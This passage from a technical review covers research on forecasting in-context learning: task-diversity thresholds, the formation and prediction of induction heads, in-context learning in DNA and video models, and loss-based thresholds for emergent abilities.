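|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 17 documents | 8 documents | The model specialises directly |
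| 512 | 17 documents | 128 documents | It uses context first, then specialises |
| 8,192 | 17 documents | 2,048 documents | It uses context over a much wider range |

The in-context phase exists only if D is well above K/(2G), which is about 69 topics here. One can calculate this task diversity threshold before training.

The numbers show only approximately where each change happens. With 512 topics, the formula for the specialised predictor's penalty, which is accurate only for large N, gives 0.5 per token at 128 documents. This is still more than the whole gain from using context. The penalty falls to 0.05 at 1,280 documents, so specialisation starts at around 128 documents and takes over gradually.

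Cagnetta and Christensen tested the theory on small transformers, choosing the best model size and training settings for each dataset. When they plotted loss against NT/(DK), the results for different vocabularies and numbers of topics fell on the same curve. Performance on new topics began to improve at the predicted amount of data, regardless of D. The K² argument is less certain than the rest, because they derived it for a learner that fits a simple table, and the evidence that it applies to transformers comes from these experiments.

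They also object to calling the specialised predictor "memorising", because it applies the D topics it has stored to new documents from those topics, which is a useful kind of generalisation. It fails only when the topic is new.

### Does the threshold last?

Raventós and colleagues found that models above the threshold kept moving towards ridge regression, and training their smaller model four times as long did not change this. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that this holds in general because, in their urn task, models trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorising. Cagnetta and Christensen go further, concluding that specialisation is inevitable as the dataset grows unless something limits the model or its training.

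A rough calculation suggests that such a limit affected the regression experiment. The larger model trained on 128 million sequences with 16 answers each, or about 2 billion answers. It had only about 262,000 numbers to learn, eight for each of 32,768 tasks. By Cagnetta and Christensen's way of counting, the model had thousands of times more data than it needed to specialise, so a shortage of data can't explain why it behaved like ridge regression instead.

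The limit probably lay in the network or in how it trained, as with Gibson and colleagues' upper threshold. Widening the larger model didn't move the regression threshold, so the training process is the more likely cause there. The topic model's formulas therefore give the earliest point at which a well-chosen model could specialise. An actual model may specialise much later or never, and predicting that requires knowing about the network as well as the data.

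### From listed tasks to ordinary text

In all these experiments, researchers defined the tasks and generated sequences from them, but natural data such as text and genomes don't come with a list of tasks. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a collection of text into tasks or measure its task diversity. Translating from French could count as one task, for example, or as a separate task for each subject and style. Without a rule for counting tasks, nobody can put a value of D into the formulas.

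"New" also has a narrow meaning here. A new regression task has different coefficients from the training tasks, but it is still linear regression and comes from the same distribution. A user's request may be unlike anything in the training text, or may combine familiar tasks in an unfamiliar way. The experiments show that a model can learn to solve a whole family of tasks from a finite sample of them, but they don't test whether it can then solve tasks from a different family.

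The sequences are also tidier than text. The examples in a regression prompt are independent, while neighbouring sentences usually repeat much of the same information. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, calculated the effect for a simplified transformer. If the inputs in a prompt are weakly correlated with each other but not with the final question, a prompt with ℓ examples works like a shorter one with

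ℓ_eff = ℓ × (1 + ρ) / (k₂ + ρ)

independent examples. Here ρ is the noise variance and k₂ measures the correlation between examples, with 1 meaning none. With ρ = 0.25 and k₂ = 3, 100 examples are worth about 38. If the final question is also correlated with the examples, the error falls, and it falls more with the kind of attention that ordinary transformers use. Counting examples or tokens in real text may therefore either overstate or understate how much a model can learn from them.

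Large language models also may not combine evidence in the Bayesian way. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property. Under this property, a Bayesian learner's prediction shouldn't shift on average when it is given more data that it generated itself, at least when the order of the data carries no information. If a language model's prediction does shift, weighing possible sources by Bayes' rule can only approximate what the model does, even if researchers find a good way to list the sources.

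## Induction heads: predicting when a mechanism will form

Forecasters who can't count the tasks in ordinary text can instead pick a mechanism that in-context learning uses and predict when it will form in the network. Induction heads suit this well because they form early in training, researchers know how they work, and a simple test can detect them.

### How an induction head completes a pattern

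Suppose each word in the text "Marta Quill repaired the clock. Then Marta" is one token. The name is invented, so the model has to get the surname from the context.

In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Quill" holds the information that "Marta" came just before. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Marta" puts most of its attention on positions that hold this information, in this case the position of "Quill". It then copies "Quill" towards the output, making it a likely next word.

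The two steps need two layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the surname and the second "Marta" have no information in common at first, so the later head has nothing to match until the earlier one copies information about the first "Marta" to the surname's position. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) checked this directly and found that removing both previous-token heads from a small language model cut one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01.

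Researchers measure that score with a standard test. They give the model a string of random tokens, often 50 long, twice in a row. During the repeat, they measure how much of a head's attention goes to the token that followed the current one in the first copy. A perfect induction head would score 1. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on what it has memorised about which words go together.

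### A sudden change early in training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, which is how much the model gains from the extra context. In models with more than one layer, the gain rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A gain of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the training loss.

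The researchers compared predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the change. The models got much better at finishing "Dursleys", a name that recurs in the passage. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. An induction head would produce both effects.

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a head could match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models, which normally gain little from context, then showed the same sudden improvement, and deeper models showed it sooner. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the gain from context.

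The evidence for large models was weaker. The researchers ran no removal experiments on their full-scale models and had as few as 15 checkpoints to show that the two changes coincided. They also acknowledged that a more general change, such as learning to combine the work of different layers, might have produced induction heads and other in-context mechanisms at the same time.

### Other heads do most few-shot work

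A model can predict the 500th token better than the 50th without being good at learning a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested these abilities separately in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose combined output represents the task that the examples demonstrate.

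To find function vector heads, researchers gave each model ten examples with the answers shuffled, so they no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correctly labelled prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In most of the models, adding the combined output of the heads that raised this probability most, while the model processed shuffled prompts, restored most of the lost accuracy.

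In the first experiment, removing either kind of head hurt few-shot accuracy. But heads that scored high on one measure also tended to score fairly high on the other, so the researchers repeated the experiment and kept the top 2% of function vector heads intact. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still hurt accuracy a lot.

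The result was reversed for the gap between the 50th and 500th tokens. Induction heads mattered more in models above about 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. So Olsson and colleagues may well have been right about the quantity they measured, but it is a poor proxy for few-shot learning.

The two kinds of head also form at different times. In the Pythia models, an open family with many public checkpoints, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000. Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until training ended. Many of them had started as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that learning induction may help a model develop the more complex mechanism. That remains a conjecture, because they didn't block induction heads during training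 to see whether function vector heads still formed, and some function vector heads never had high induction scores.

Few-shot accuracy did begin to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, although most of the improvement came later. Their formation is still worth predicting because it marks the beginning of few-shot ability.

### A formula for the formation point

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a rule that would give the formation point before training starts. They trained models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, varying two settings. The batch size, B, is the number of text sequences that the model processes before each update of its weights. The context size, C, is the number of tokens in each sequence. They added six Pythia models, for 35 in all,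 and took the emergence point to be the place where the best head's score first turned upwards. The fitted rule is

tokens at formation = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38, where T = e^13.26, or about 574,000

For a batch size of 16 and a context size of 128, the two powers are about 5.7 and 6.3, which gives 21 million tokens. Pythia used 1,024 and 2,048, and the powers are about 79 and 18:

| Training run | Batch size | Context size | Predicted tokens | Predicted updates |
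|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 16 | 128 | 21 million | 10,200 |
| Pythia | 1,024 | 2,048 | 0.82 billion | 390 |

Induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens when the batch size or context size is larger. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23% and raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context size cuts updates by 35% and raises tokens by 30%.

The Pythia prediction is too early. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested five Pythia training runs and found almost no induction in any of them at 1.07 billion tokens. By the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion, induction heads had formed in all five. The formula is off by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6, even though Pythia models were among those used to fit it.

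Across all 35 models, the correlation between predicted and observed tokens was 0.986. Part of that is automatic, because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by B and C, which varied enormously between runs. As a harder test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the rule on 28 of the models and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. They did this five times, and the rule explained between 77% and 93% of the variance, which is still very good for a formula with two inputs. When they repeated six of the configurations with three seeds each, the formation point typically varied by 2% to 16%.

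Model size made no detectable difference to when induction heads formed. When the researchers added it to the formula, its exponent was −0.003, with a margin of error many times larger. In GPT-3's arithmetic, by contrast, ability seemed to depend entirely on size. But the evidence on induction heads is strongest for models up to 350 million parameters. Above that, it comes only from Pythia, which has no public checkpoint between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens, so a moderate effect of size could go unnoticed.

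OLMo, another open model family, poses a more serious problem for the formula. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) examined ten checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and dated its induction heads to the checkpoint at 23 billion tokens; the previous one examined was at 10 billion. Each update used about 2 million tokens, as in Pythia, so the formula predicts formation before 1 billion tokens for any common context size. Howe likewise found that an OLMo model crossed the threshold for copying between 8 and 12 billion tokens. The studies defined formation differently, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference from the prediction.

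One possible reason is that the formula leaves out other training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The exponents aren't universal either. *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), an earlier version of the work, used the square root of B × C. The researchers also suspect that longer contexts eventually stop helping, because a longer text contains more places where the match could be. They tested contexts of up to a few thousand tokens, far shorter than those of current models.

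### Repeated word pairs

Batch size and context size affect when induction heads form, but the training text determines whether they form at all. Aoyama and colleagues describe the text with two quantities that make the idea of burstiness more precise. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context, and reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before.

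In "red cup blue plate red cup blue bowl", three of the eight words are repeats, so the frequency is 0.375. The second "red" and the second "cup" are followed by the same words as the first time, but the second "blue" isn't, so the reliability is two thirds.

The researchers trained 60 small models on artificial text that had realistic word-pair statistics but different combinations of frequency and reliability. The boundary between success and failure was close to

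reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If only 1% of tokens are repeats, the pairs have to recur 89% of the time for induction heads to form. The required reliability falls to 37% when the frequency of repeats is 10%, and to 16% when it is 90%. Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed when the frequency was 10% and the reliability 90%, but not when the values were swapped, although both texts contained the same number of repeated pairs. With the values swapped, copying would usually have given the wrong word.

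Changing the share of real text passages that contained repeated pairs made the heads stronger or weaker, but it didn't significantly change when they began to form. No particular batch of data seems to trigger their formation, either. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the most influential training samples were spread evenly over training, and that induction heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in the formation window. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), researchers reset the weights of induction heads during training, and the model ended up with more induction heads than it would have had without the resets.

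Timing can still matter if the repetition arrives late. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) mixed repeated passages into plain text at a chosen step. The ability formed in all ten runs above a certain concentration of repeated passages and in none of the twelve runs below it. But models that had trained on plain text for too long never learned it, even though their validation loss had kept falling smoothly.

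### Seeds and attention patterns

Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives the same prediction for every run with the same settings. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked at how much such runs differ. They used Pythia models of 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. The tasks included finishing a string of numbers that had appeared earlier in the prompt, completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence had received something.

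They counted an ability as present once the model ranked the correct token as most likely. The number-copying ability appeared at widely different training steps, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. All ten models succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models generally learned the task earlier. The probability of the correct token also jumped, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create the effect. These results extend Zhao and colleagues' finding about seeds from the end of training to the whole of training.

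This seems to conflict with the formula, which doesn't include model size and left little variation between seeds. The difference probably arises because Aoyama and colleagues dated the first strong induction head, while Baherwani and colleagues dated success on a particular prompt, which may need several heads to work together. Baherwani and colleagues' simplest task was completing a repeated word, and even small models solved it early.

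To find out what had changed at the jump, the researchers compared the last checkpoint without an ability and the first one with it. They ran the prompt through the later model and recorded its attention patterns, or how strongly each token attended to every other. They then ran the same prompt through the earlier model while imposing the later patterns on up to 16 of its heads. They left the rest of the earlier model unchanged, including how it processed the information the heads collected. This restored most of the missing performance.

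So the earlier model could already use the right information but wasn't attending to it. An ability can therefore be almost complete while its test score is still near zero. The evidence is strongest for individual prompts, because Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they were testing. For the copying task in the largest models, the heads chosen for different prompts overlapped much more than chance would predict, but far from completely.

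### Why some attention patterns take longer to learn

Real text has no single correct attention pattern, so the researchers built two artificial tasks that each have one. In the first, each output was 0 or 1 depending on whether a fixed subset of the input cells contained an even or odd number of ones. Knowing only part of the subset doesn't help, because one unknown cell can reverse the answer.

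With 8 input cells, models learned subsets of any size. With 16, subsets of about half the cells became hard to learn. With 32, models almost always failed to learn the subset within 10,000 steps unless it contained only one cell or all of them. Intermediate sizes are probably harder partly because there are more possible subsets to choose from. There are 16 ways to choose one cell from 16, but 12,870 ways to choose eight.

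The second task separated the length of the context from the complexity of the pattern. Each new cell depended only on three neighbouring cells in the previous row, however long the row was. The loss still stayed flat for longer with longer rows, and with 512 cells the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. Pushing the heads' attention towards the correct cells shortened the flat period to about 100 steps at every length.

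More attention heads also helped on both tasks, perhaps because each head gives the model another chance to find the pattern. That could be why larger models succeed earlier. But these patterns depend on position, while an induction head has to match content, and the researchers warn that content-based patterns may behave differently.

### Forecasting a single training run

A developer can't use a formula based on the settings to tell whether a particular run will be early or late. Howe tried to predict this by watching for the first half of the mechanism, the previous-token head. If that head has to form before the induction head can work, its appearance should give advance warning.

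Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The ability to copy repeated sequences appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. As an early warning, Howe used the step at which a previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10. The order in which the models reached this score almost perfectly matched the order in which they learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning came 975 steps before the ability appeared, about 15% of the time it took to appear.

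An alarm based on training loss, with its threshold chosen in hindsight, had the same rank correlation. But its median warning was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it went off after the ability had appeared, so it was detecting the jump as it happened. A forecast therefore needs two scores, one for how well it predicts the order of events and one for how much warning it gives.

Howe used 15 of the runs to set an error range of 300 steps, and all 15 remaining runs fell within it. Seeds differed by up to 1,750 steps, so the rule is clearly better than guessing the same step for every run. Howe then finalized the rule and published it before training new models. The rule gave a correct range for all ten runs of a wider model on text with less repetition, and for nine out of ten runs on a new language.

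To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could never acquire the ability, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15 original runs of this kind. This was an easy test, though, because apart from the repeats, each token in that language depended only on the one before it, so a previous-token head was useful only for induction.

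Howe therefore designed a language in which the previous token also helped to predict the next one. Previous-token heads now formed because they were useful even without induction, and the alarm went off falsely in all ten runs where induction was impossible. A combined alarm, which also required an early improvement in copying behaviour, gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs, ranked the ten successful runs perfectly and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

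The fixed delay of 975 steps had a weakness too. Halving the learning rate or the batch size made the delay about 2.3 times as long. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant 84% of the time to emergence, which gives a better rule:

step of emergence ≈ 1.19 × step of alarm

If the alarm came at step 10,000, the ability should appear at about step 11,900. Howe's range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step would run from step 11,100 to step 13,600. This rule was correct for all five runs at a learning rate Howe hadn't used before. Nobody knows why the fraction is 84%, or whether it would be the same for another ability.

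### From small models to large ones

The order of events is the same in public language models. In an OLMo-2 model at 1 billion tokens, Howe found a previous-token head but no ability to copy. By the next public checkpoint, at 21 billion tokens, the model could copy. This supports the mechanism, but the checkpoints are too far apart to test the timing. Dong reports a median error of 5% when using the precursor to estimate when induction forms in six models that weren't used to fit the rule. A low error is weaker evidence for any Pythia models among them, because Pythia models share the same batch and context sizes and form induction heads at nearly the same point, so guessing that point every time would also give a low error.

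The careful forecasts for single runs all come from two-layer models learning artificial languages. Howe could train these models on one consumer graphics card. A frontier developer usually has only one full-scale run, so it would have to calibrate the rule and measure false alarms on smaller models, then assume the results hold at full scale.

Howe also knew which part to watch, because researchers had already worked out how induction heads work. For most abilities that worry safety researchers, nobody has identified the parts, let alone which forms first. The trap language shows that knowing one part may not be enough, because that part can form for an unrelated reason.

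Even a correct forecast covers only when the mechanism forms, and the mechanism can change afterwards. Xu found only about a one-third overlap between the heads that performed induction when it first appeared and those that performed it at the end of training. One small Pythia model later lost much of its induction ability. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) found that, in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the direct contribution of heads favouring a copied answer peaked at 9 billion training tokens and had fallen by more than 85% by 336 billion.

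Few-shot learning would need its own forecast. Some function vector heads begin as induction heads, so induction could serve as an early sign, but in Pythia about 15,000 steps separated the two. Function vector heads also strengthen gradually, so a forecaster would have to predict their strength at a given step rather than the moment they appear.

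## Genomes and video: in-context learning outside language

Most evidence on in-context learning comes from models trained on text, or on small datasets that researchers designed to produce the ability. This evidence doesn't show whether a large model trained on other natural data would develop the ability without anyone planning it.

In-context learning may depend on special properties of human language, such as parallel phrasing and parts that combine into larger wholes. Or it may follow from predicting any richly structured data, in which case a large enough model of something else should have it too. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested these rival predictions on a model of DNA in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*. They point out that both could be partly right, because genomes may share with language whatever statistical property matters, such as burstiness.

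### Why next-token prediction might be enough

The second prediction has a mathematical argument behind it, from Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*. The lowest possible loss at any position in a sequence is the uncertainty that remains about the next token once the earlier ones are known. If h(ℓ) is that uncertainty after ℓ tokens, then for data whose statistics don't depend on position

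h(ℓ + 1) ≤ h(ℓ)

Riechers and colleagues define in-context learning as the fall in a model's loss as its context grows. An ideal predictor can ignore an extra token, so on average the token can't make its predictions worse. If the token carries useful information, a model that approaches the lowest possible loss has to use it, and its loss falls.

How much the loss falls depends on the data. If every training sequence records flips of the same biased coin, the model can store the bias in its weights, and the context adds nothing. Suppose instead that each sequence comes from a different coin, drawn from a large bag with evenly spread biases. The model then has to infer the coin's bias from the flips. Its average loss starts at 0.69, falls to about 0.54 after ten flips and 0.505 after a hundred, and approaches 0.5. For long sequences, the loss after ℓ flips exceeds that limit by about 1/(2ℓ),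 so doubling the number of flips halves the excess. Small transformers trained on such sequences closely matched the calculated curves.

The guarantee holds only on average. For a fair coin, the same model's first prediction of 50% heads is exactly right. After one head, it predicts 67% because most coins in the bag are biased, and its expected loss rises from 0.69 to 0.75. It needs many more flips to correct the mistake. Performance on any one task therefore depends on the other tasks in the training data, and a few examples can make it worse.

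The argument doesn't depend on the type of network. Riechers and colleagues created a synthetic dataset in which half the sequences mentioned Mr Dursley and half Mr Wonka. A transformer suddenly learned to reuse whichever name had already appeared. A recurrent network, which can't form induction heads, improved just as suddenly and ended with almost the same loss. But the argument applies only to models that have reached a low loss, and a given network may not. Chan and colleagues' recurrent networks, for example, never learned to use the context.

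This definition also differs from what most people mean by in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt's work on attention heads showed that a falling loss doesn't guarantee few-shot learning. Riechers and colleagues limit their claims to sequences like those in training, but they end with a broad prediction that models that learn by next-token prediction on vision, sound or touch should show direct counterparts of in-context learning.

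### One hundred rules written in DNA

Evo2, from the Arc Institute, is a family of models that predict the next nucleotide (A, C, G or T) in a DNA sequence. The largest has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. Evo2's training included no worked examples of tasks. Breslow and colleagues compared Evo2 with base models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The largest Qwen3 model in the study, with 14 billion parameters, took about 40% more computation to train than the largest Evo2 model.

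The researchers needed tasks that both kinds of model could attempt with very few symbols, so they chose 100 rules that each turn one eight-bit string into another. Thirty are basic operations, such as reversing the string or filling it with its more common bit, and the rest combine two operations.

One rule flips every bit and then sets the first four to zero. Suppose A stands for 0, T stands for 1, and G separates the examples:

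| | Input | Output | As nucleotides |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 01011100 | 00000011 | ATATTTAA AAAAAATT |
| Second example | 11010110 | 00001001 | TTATATTA AAAATAAT |
| Question | 10010101 | ? | TAATATAT |

The model receives all this as one unbroken string:

> ATATTTAAAAAAAATTGTTATATTAAAAATAATGTAATATAT

The correct continuation is AAAATATA, or 00001010. For Qwen3, the researchers replaced the letters with randomly chosen digits. They changed the symbols in every trial and left out the arrow between input and output, so the model had to work out the layout as well as the rule.

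An answer counted only if all eight symbols were right. With eight trials for each of the 100 rules, the percentages were as follows, with standard errors of about two to four points:

| Model | 1 example | 8 examples | 32 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo2, 1 billion parameters | 13.1 | 18.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Evo2, 7 billion | 14.5 | 22.6 | 29.8 | 41.0 |
| Evo2, 40 billion | 15.0 | 21.6 | 28.9 | 41.1 |
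| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 13.4 | 19.5 | 16.8 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 14.0 | 20.6 | 25.5 | 33.8 |

Breslow and colleagues describe accuracy as rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each doubling should add about the same number of points. The largest Evo2 model gained an average of 3.7 points per doubling, but the first doubling added half a point and the last added 6.6. A straight line fitted to its scores with one to eight examples would predict about 29% accuracy at 128 examples, 12 points too low.

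### Are the models learning the rules?

A model could get some answers right without learning any rule. About a quarter of the correct answers were all zeros or all ones, and models produced such answers far too often when they had few examples, which explains much of their accuracy with one example. The researchers therefore compared each model with a baseline that always gives the most common output in the prompt. The baseline didn't improve with more examples. The largest Evo2 model was significantly better than the baseline from 16 examples, the 7-billion-parameter model from 32 and the smallest from 64. Qwen3 models above 0.6 billion parameters were consistently better only at 128 examples.

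That baseline doesn't rule out copying the output of a similar example. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so a prompt with 128 examples contains half of them. If a rule depends on just four of the bits, about eight of those examples will have the right output, and a model could copy it from one of them. Copying can't explain success on a rule that gives every input a different output, such as flipping all eight bits. The largest Evo2 model got that rule right in five of eight trials, and did equally well when the rule was to repeat the input unchanged. Eight trials is a very small sample, but guessing would almost never produce even one correct answer.

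Breslow and colleagues also tested whether the 7-billion-parameter Evo2 could judge if stretches of human DNA were promoters, regions where a cell starts reading a gene. They excluded promoters with a well-known marker that would have made the task easy. The label after each example was a run of a single nucleotide, and the labels were chosen anew for each trial. Accuracy rose from 48.2% with one example to 63.6% with 16 and 68.6% with 256, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the labels among 16 examples, accuracy fell to 50.2%, which makes this task learning by Pan and colleagues' standard.

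### Why the scores don't rank the two models

Evo2 beat Qwen3 at comparable sizes, but Breslow and colleagues say this doesn't make it the better in-context learner. Like the DNA Evo2 was trained on, these prompts are long sequences made up of a few symbols, whereas Qwen3 saw few long strings of digits in training. Evo2 also mixes attention with convolution, an operation that combines nearby symbols, and this design does better than an ordinary transformer on long DNA sequences.

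The layout of the prompt also mattered a lot. Qwen3's largest model repeated its input correctly in only one of eight trials, though Qwen3 base models do this easily when the examples have arrows and line breaks. Writing the strings as 0s and 1s didn't fix the problem, because Qwen3's training text had included exercises with bits, so its scores rose enormously. The researchers present the result as proof that in-context learning exists in Evo2 and leave the comparison with Qwen3 open.

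This is good evidence that a model doesn't need human language to learn from examples, but it doesn't show that any structured data is enough. Genomes contain repeated motifs and long-range dependencies, which could have the same effect as repetition in text. Breslow and colleagues favour the idea that in-context learning comes from compressing large amounts of data. However, they didn't train a model on DNA with the repeats removed, which would help separate that idea from an explanation based on particular properties of the data.

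### A colour scramble for video models

In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial video generators in October and November 2026. These were Gemini Omni 1.1, from Google, where the researchers work, and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. Both accept images and videos in the prompt.

They wanted a task that was unlikely to be in the training data, so they invented a way of scrambling colours. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, and the new values are

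new red = 255 − blue

new green = green

new blue = (red + 128) mod 256

A pixel with values 200, 100 and 50 becomes 205, 100 and 72. Every prompt described this rule in words, even those with no examples, so any improvement had to come from the examples. The researchers measured the error as a percentage of the error from leaving the picture unchanged.

With no examples, Omni 1.1 did about as badly as doing nothing. The researchers then tried 32 ways of arranging the prompt, such as giving the examples as separate files, tiling them in a grid or playing them one after another. For still images, one example lowered the error in 31 of the 32 formats. Four examples did better than one in 28 formats for images and 20 for video.

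In the main version of the task, the researchers used up to ten examples and fitted a power law:

error = c × k^β

Here k is the number of examples and c is the fitted error with one example. Each doubling of k cut the error by 5.9%, and the fit explained 86% of the variance in the results. Going from one example to ten would cut the error by only about 18%. The fit covers a single task and leaves out the drop in error from no examples to one.

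Much of that first drop may have little to do with learning the rule. An example that showed only the finished picture helped nearly as much as a matching pair of original and finished pictures. The finished picture shows what the results should look like, but not which original colour turned into which new one. Seeing it seems to help the model carry out an instruction that it couldn't follow from words alone. Hochlehnert and colleagues compare this to task recognition. They say the later, gradual gains look more like task learning, but acknowledge that they would need further controls to tell the two apart.

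### Where more examples hurt

The researchers also tried eight other tasks, four in computer vision and four in visual reasoning. Examples helped most where the desired format was hard to describe. In one task, the model had to colour every surface in a video according to the direction it faced. Omni 1.1's average error was 72 degrees without examples. Part of this error came from using the wrong colour scheme, and correcting for that mathematically reduced it to 55 degrees. One example reduced the corrected error to 47 degrees, and four more hardly changed it. Specialised programs typically achieve 13 to 25 degrees on similar tests.

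On several reasoning tasks, performance improved and then got worse as examples were added. When the models had to show where a ball would land after rolling down a set of planks, the error was lowest with two or three examples. Seedance 2.5 got worse after one example on a task with grids of cells that change by fixed rules. One possible cause is that the models sometimes blended scenes from different examples. Another, in the ball task, is the layout of the prompt. The examples and the question shared one frame of fixed size, so with five examples the question occupied only a sixth of it. Extrapolating from the early improvement on these tasks would wrongly predict further improvement.

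On the colour scramble, Hochlehnert and colleagues generated ten answers per picture and picked the one closest to the correct result. This reduced the error more when the prompt had more examples. If errors ranged evenly from 80% to 100% with one example and from 50% to 100% with ten, the average error would fall by 15 points, but the lowest error would fall by 30. The real results were similar, in that the worst attempts stayed about equally bad while the best ones improved a lot.

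So extra examples helped the model produce a good answer in at least one of several attempts more than they helped it do so reliably. A test with one attempt per question would miss most of this improvement. The figures are an upper limit, because the researchers used the correct result to choose the best answer. A user who doesn't have the correct result would need another way to recognise a good answer.

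### What the two cases say about prediction

The video results are weaker evidence than the genome results on whether in-context learning depends on language. Both video models follow written instructions, so they have learned from text as well as pictures. Hochlehnert and colleagues leave open whether a model trained only on video would learn from examples. Many video generators also learn by removing noise from corrupted footage, and Riechers and colleagues' argument about next-token prediction doesn't directly cover that kind of training.

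One smaller experiment comes closer to what that argument describes. The researchers used Wan 2.1, an open-weight video model that works by removing noise. They gave it the start of a clip and three possible continuations of the same event, filmed from different positions, with no text prompt. The model gave the best score to the continuation from the correct camera in 197 of 198 cases. It was clearly using the context, but matching a camera angle is much easier than learning a new rule.

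Riechers and colleagues published their general prediction in May 2025, before either study, and it has held up so far. But Evo2 could already learn from examples when it was released that February, and Breslow and colleagues did not report this until November. The two video models were also already on sale when the researchers tested them.

The prediction also didn't give a model size. Even the smallest Evo2 model could do the bit-string task with enough examples, so the ability could emerge at any size below a billion parameters. The Evo2 models also differed in how much data they were trained on, which makes it hard to attribute the improvement from 1 to 7 billion parameters to size. Going from 7 to 40 billion made almost no difference.

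It was just as hard to foresee which tasks each model would do better on. Qwen3 was better than Evo2 at shifting a string by one place. Breslow and colleagues suggest that Evo2 struggled because such shifts are rare in DNA, where losing one nucleotide can ruin a whole protein. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the scores.

They list system logs, chess games and climate projections among the data researchers could study next. A proper forecast would specify the task, the model size and the number of examples before anyone trained the model. It would also need training data that nobody had arranged to encourage in-context learning. *Time Series as Language* (2026) describes a forecasting model whose developers filled each training context with segments of the same long series, so that the model would learn the patterns the segments shared. If that model learns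 from examples, that would be little evidence about whether in-context learning arises unplanned.

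## Llama 2 learning Basque: when loss fails to predict ability

Pretraining loss would be a convenient guide to a model's abilities because developers already measure it, can forecast it with a scaling law, and don't have to guess which abilities to test. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed using it to compare different developers' models and to inform shared safety standards. His proposal makes sense only if models with the same loss have much the same abilities.

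The best-known evidence that they do comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, in which Du, Zeng and colleagues trained 31 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The other 28 had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens. The researchers tested them in each language on trivia, everyday events, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exams, and math word problems.

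Scores plotted against loss fell on the same curve for models of every size. A small model trained for a long time did as well as a large model trained briefly if their losses were equal. Plotting scores against computation gave separate curves on most tests.

Scores on eight of the twelve tests rose steadily as loss fell. On the exams and mathematics problems, in both languages, models stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. At that loss, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 11%. The 6-billion-parameter models trained on up to 250 billion tokens stayed near chance, while the one trained on 3 trillion tokens rose above it.

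Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss. If η is the threshold, the score above chance is zero when the loss is above η and rises as the loss falls below it. For a fixed amount of training data, the scaling law for loss reduces to L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove. The emergence point in parameters is then

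N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

More training data lowers L∞, so a smaller model can reach the threshold.

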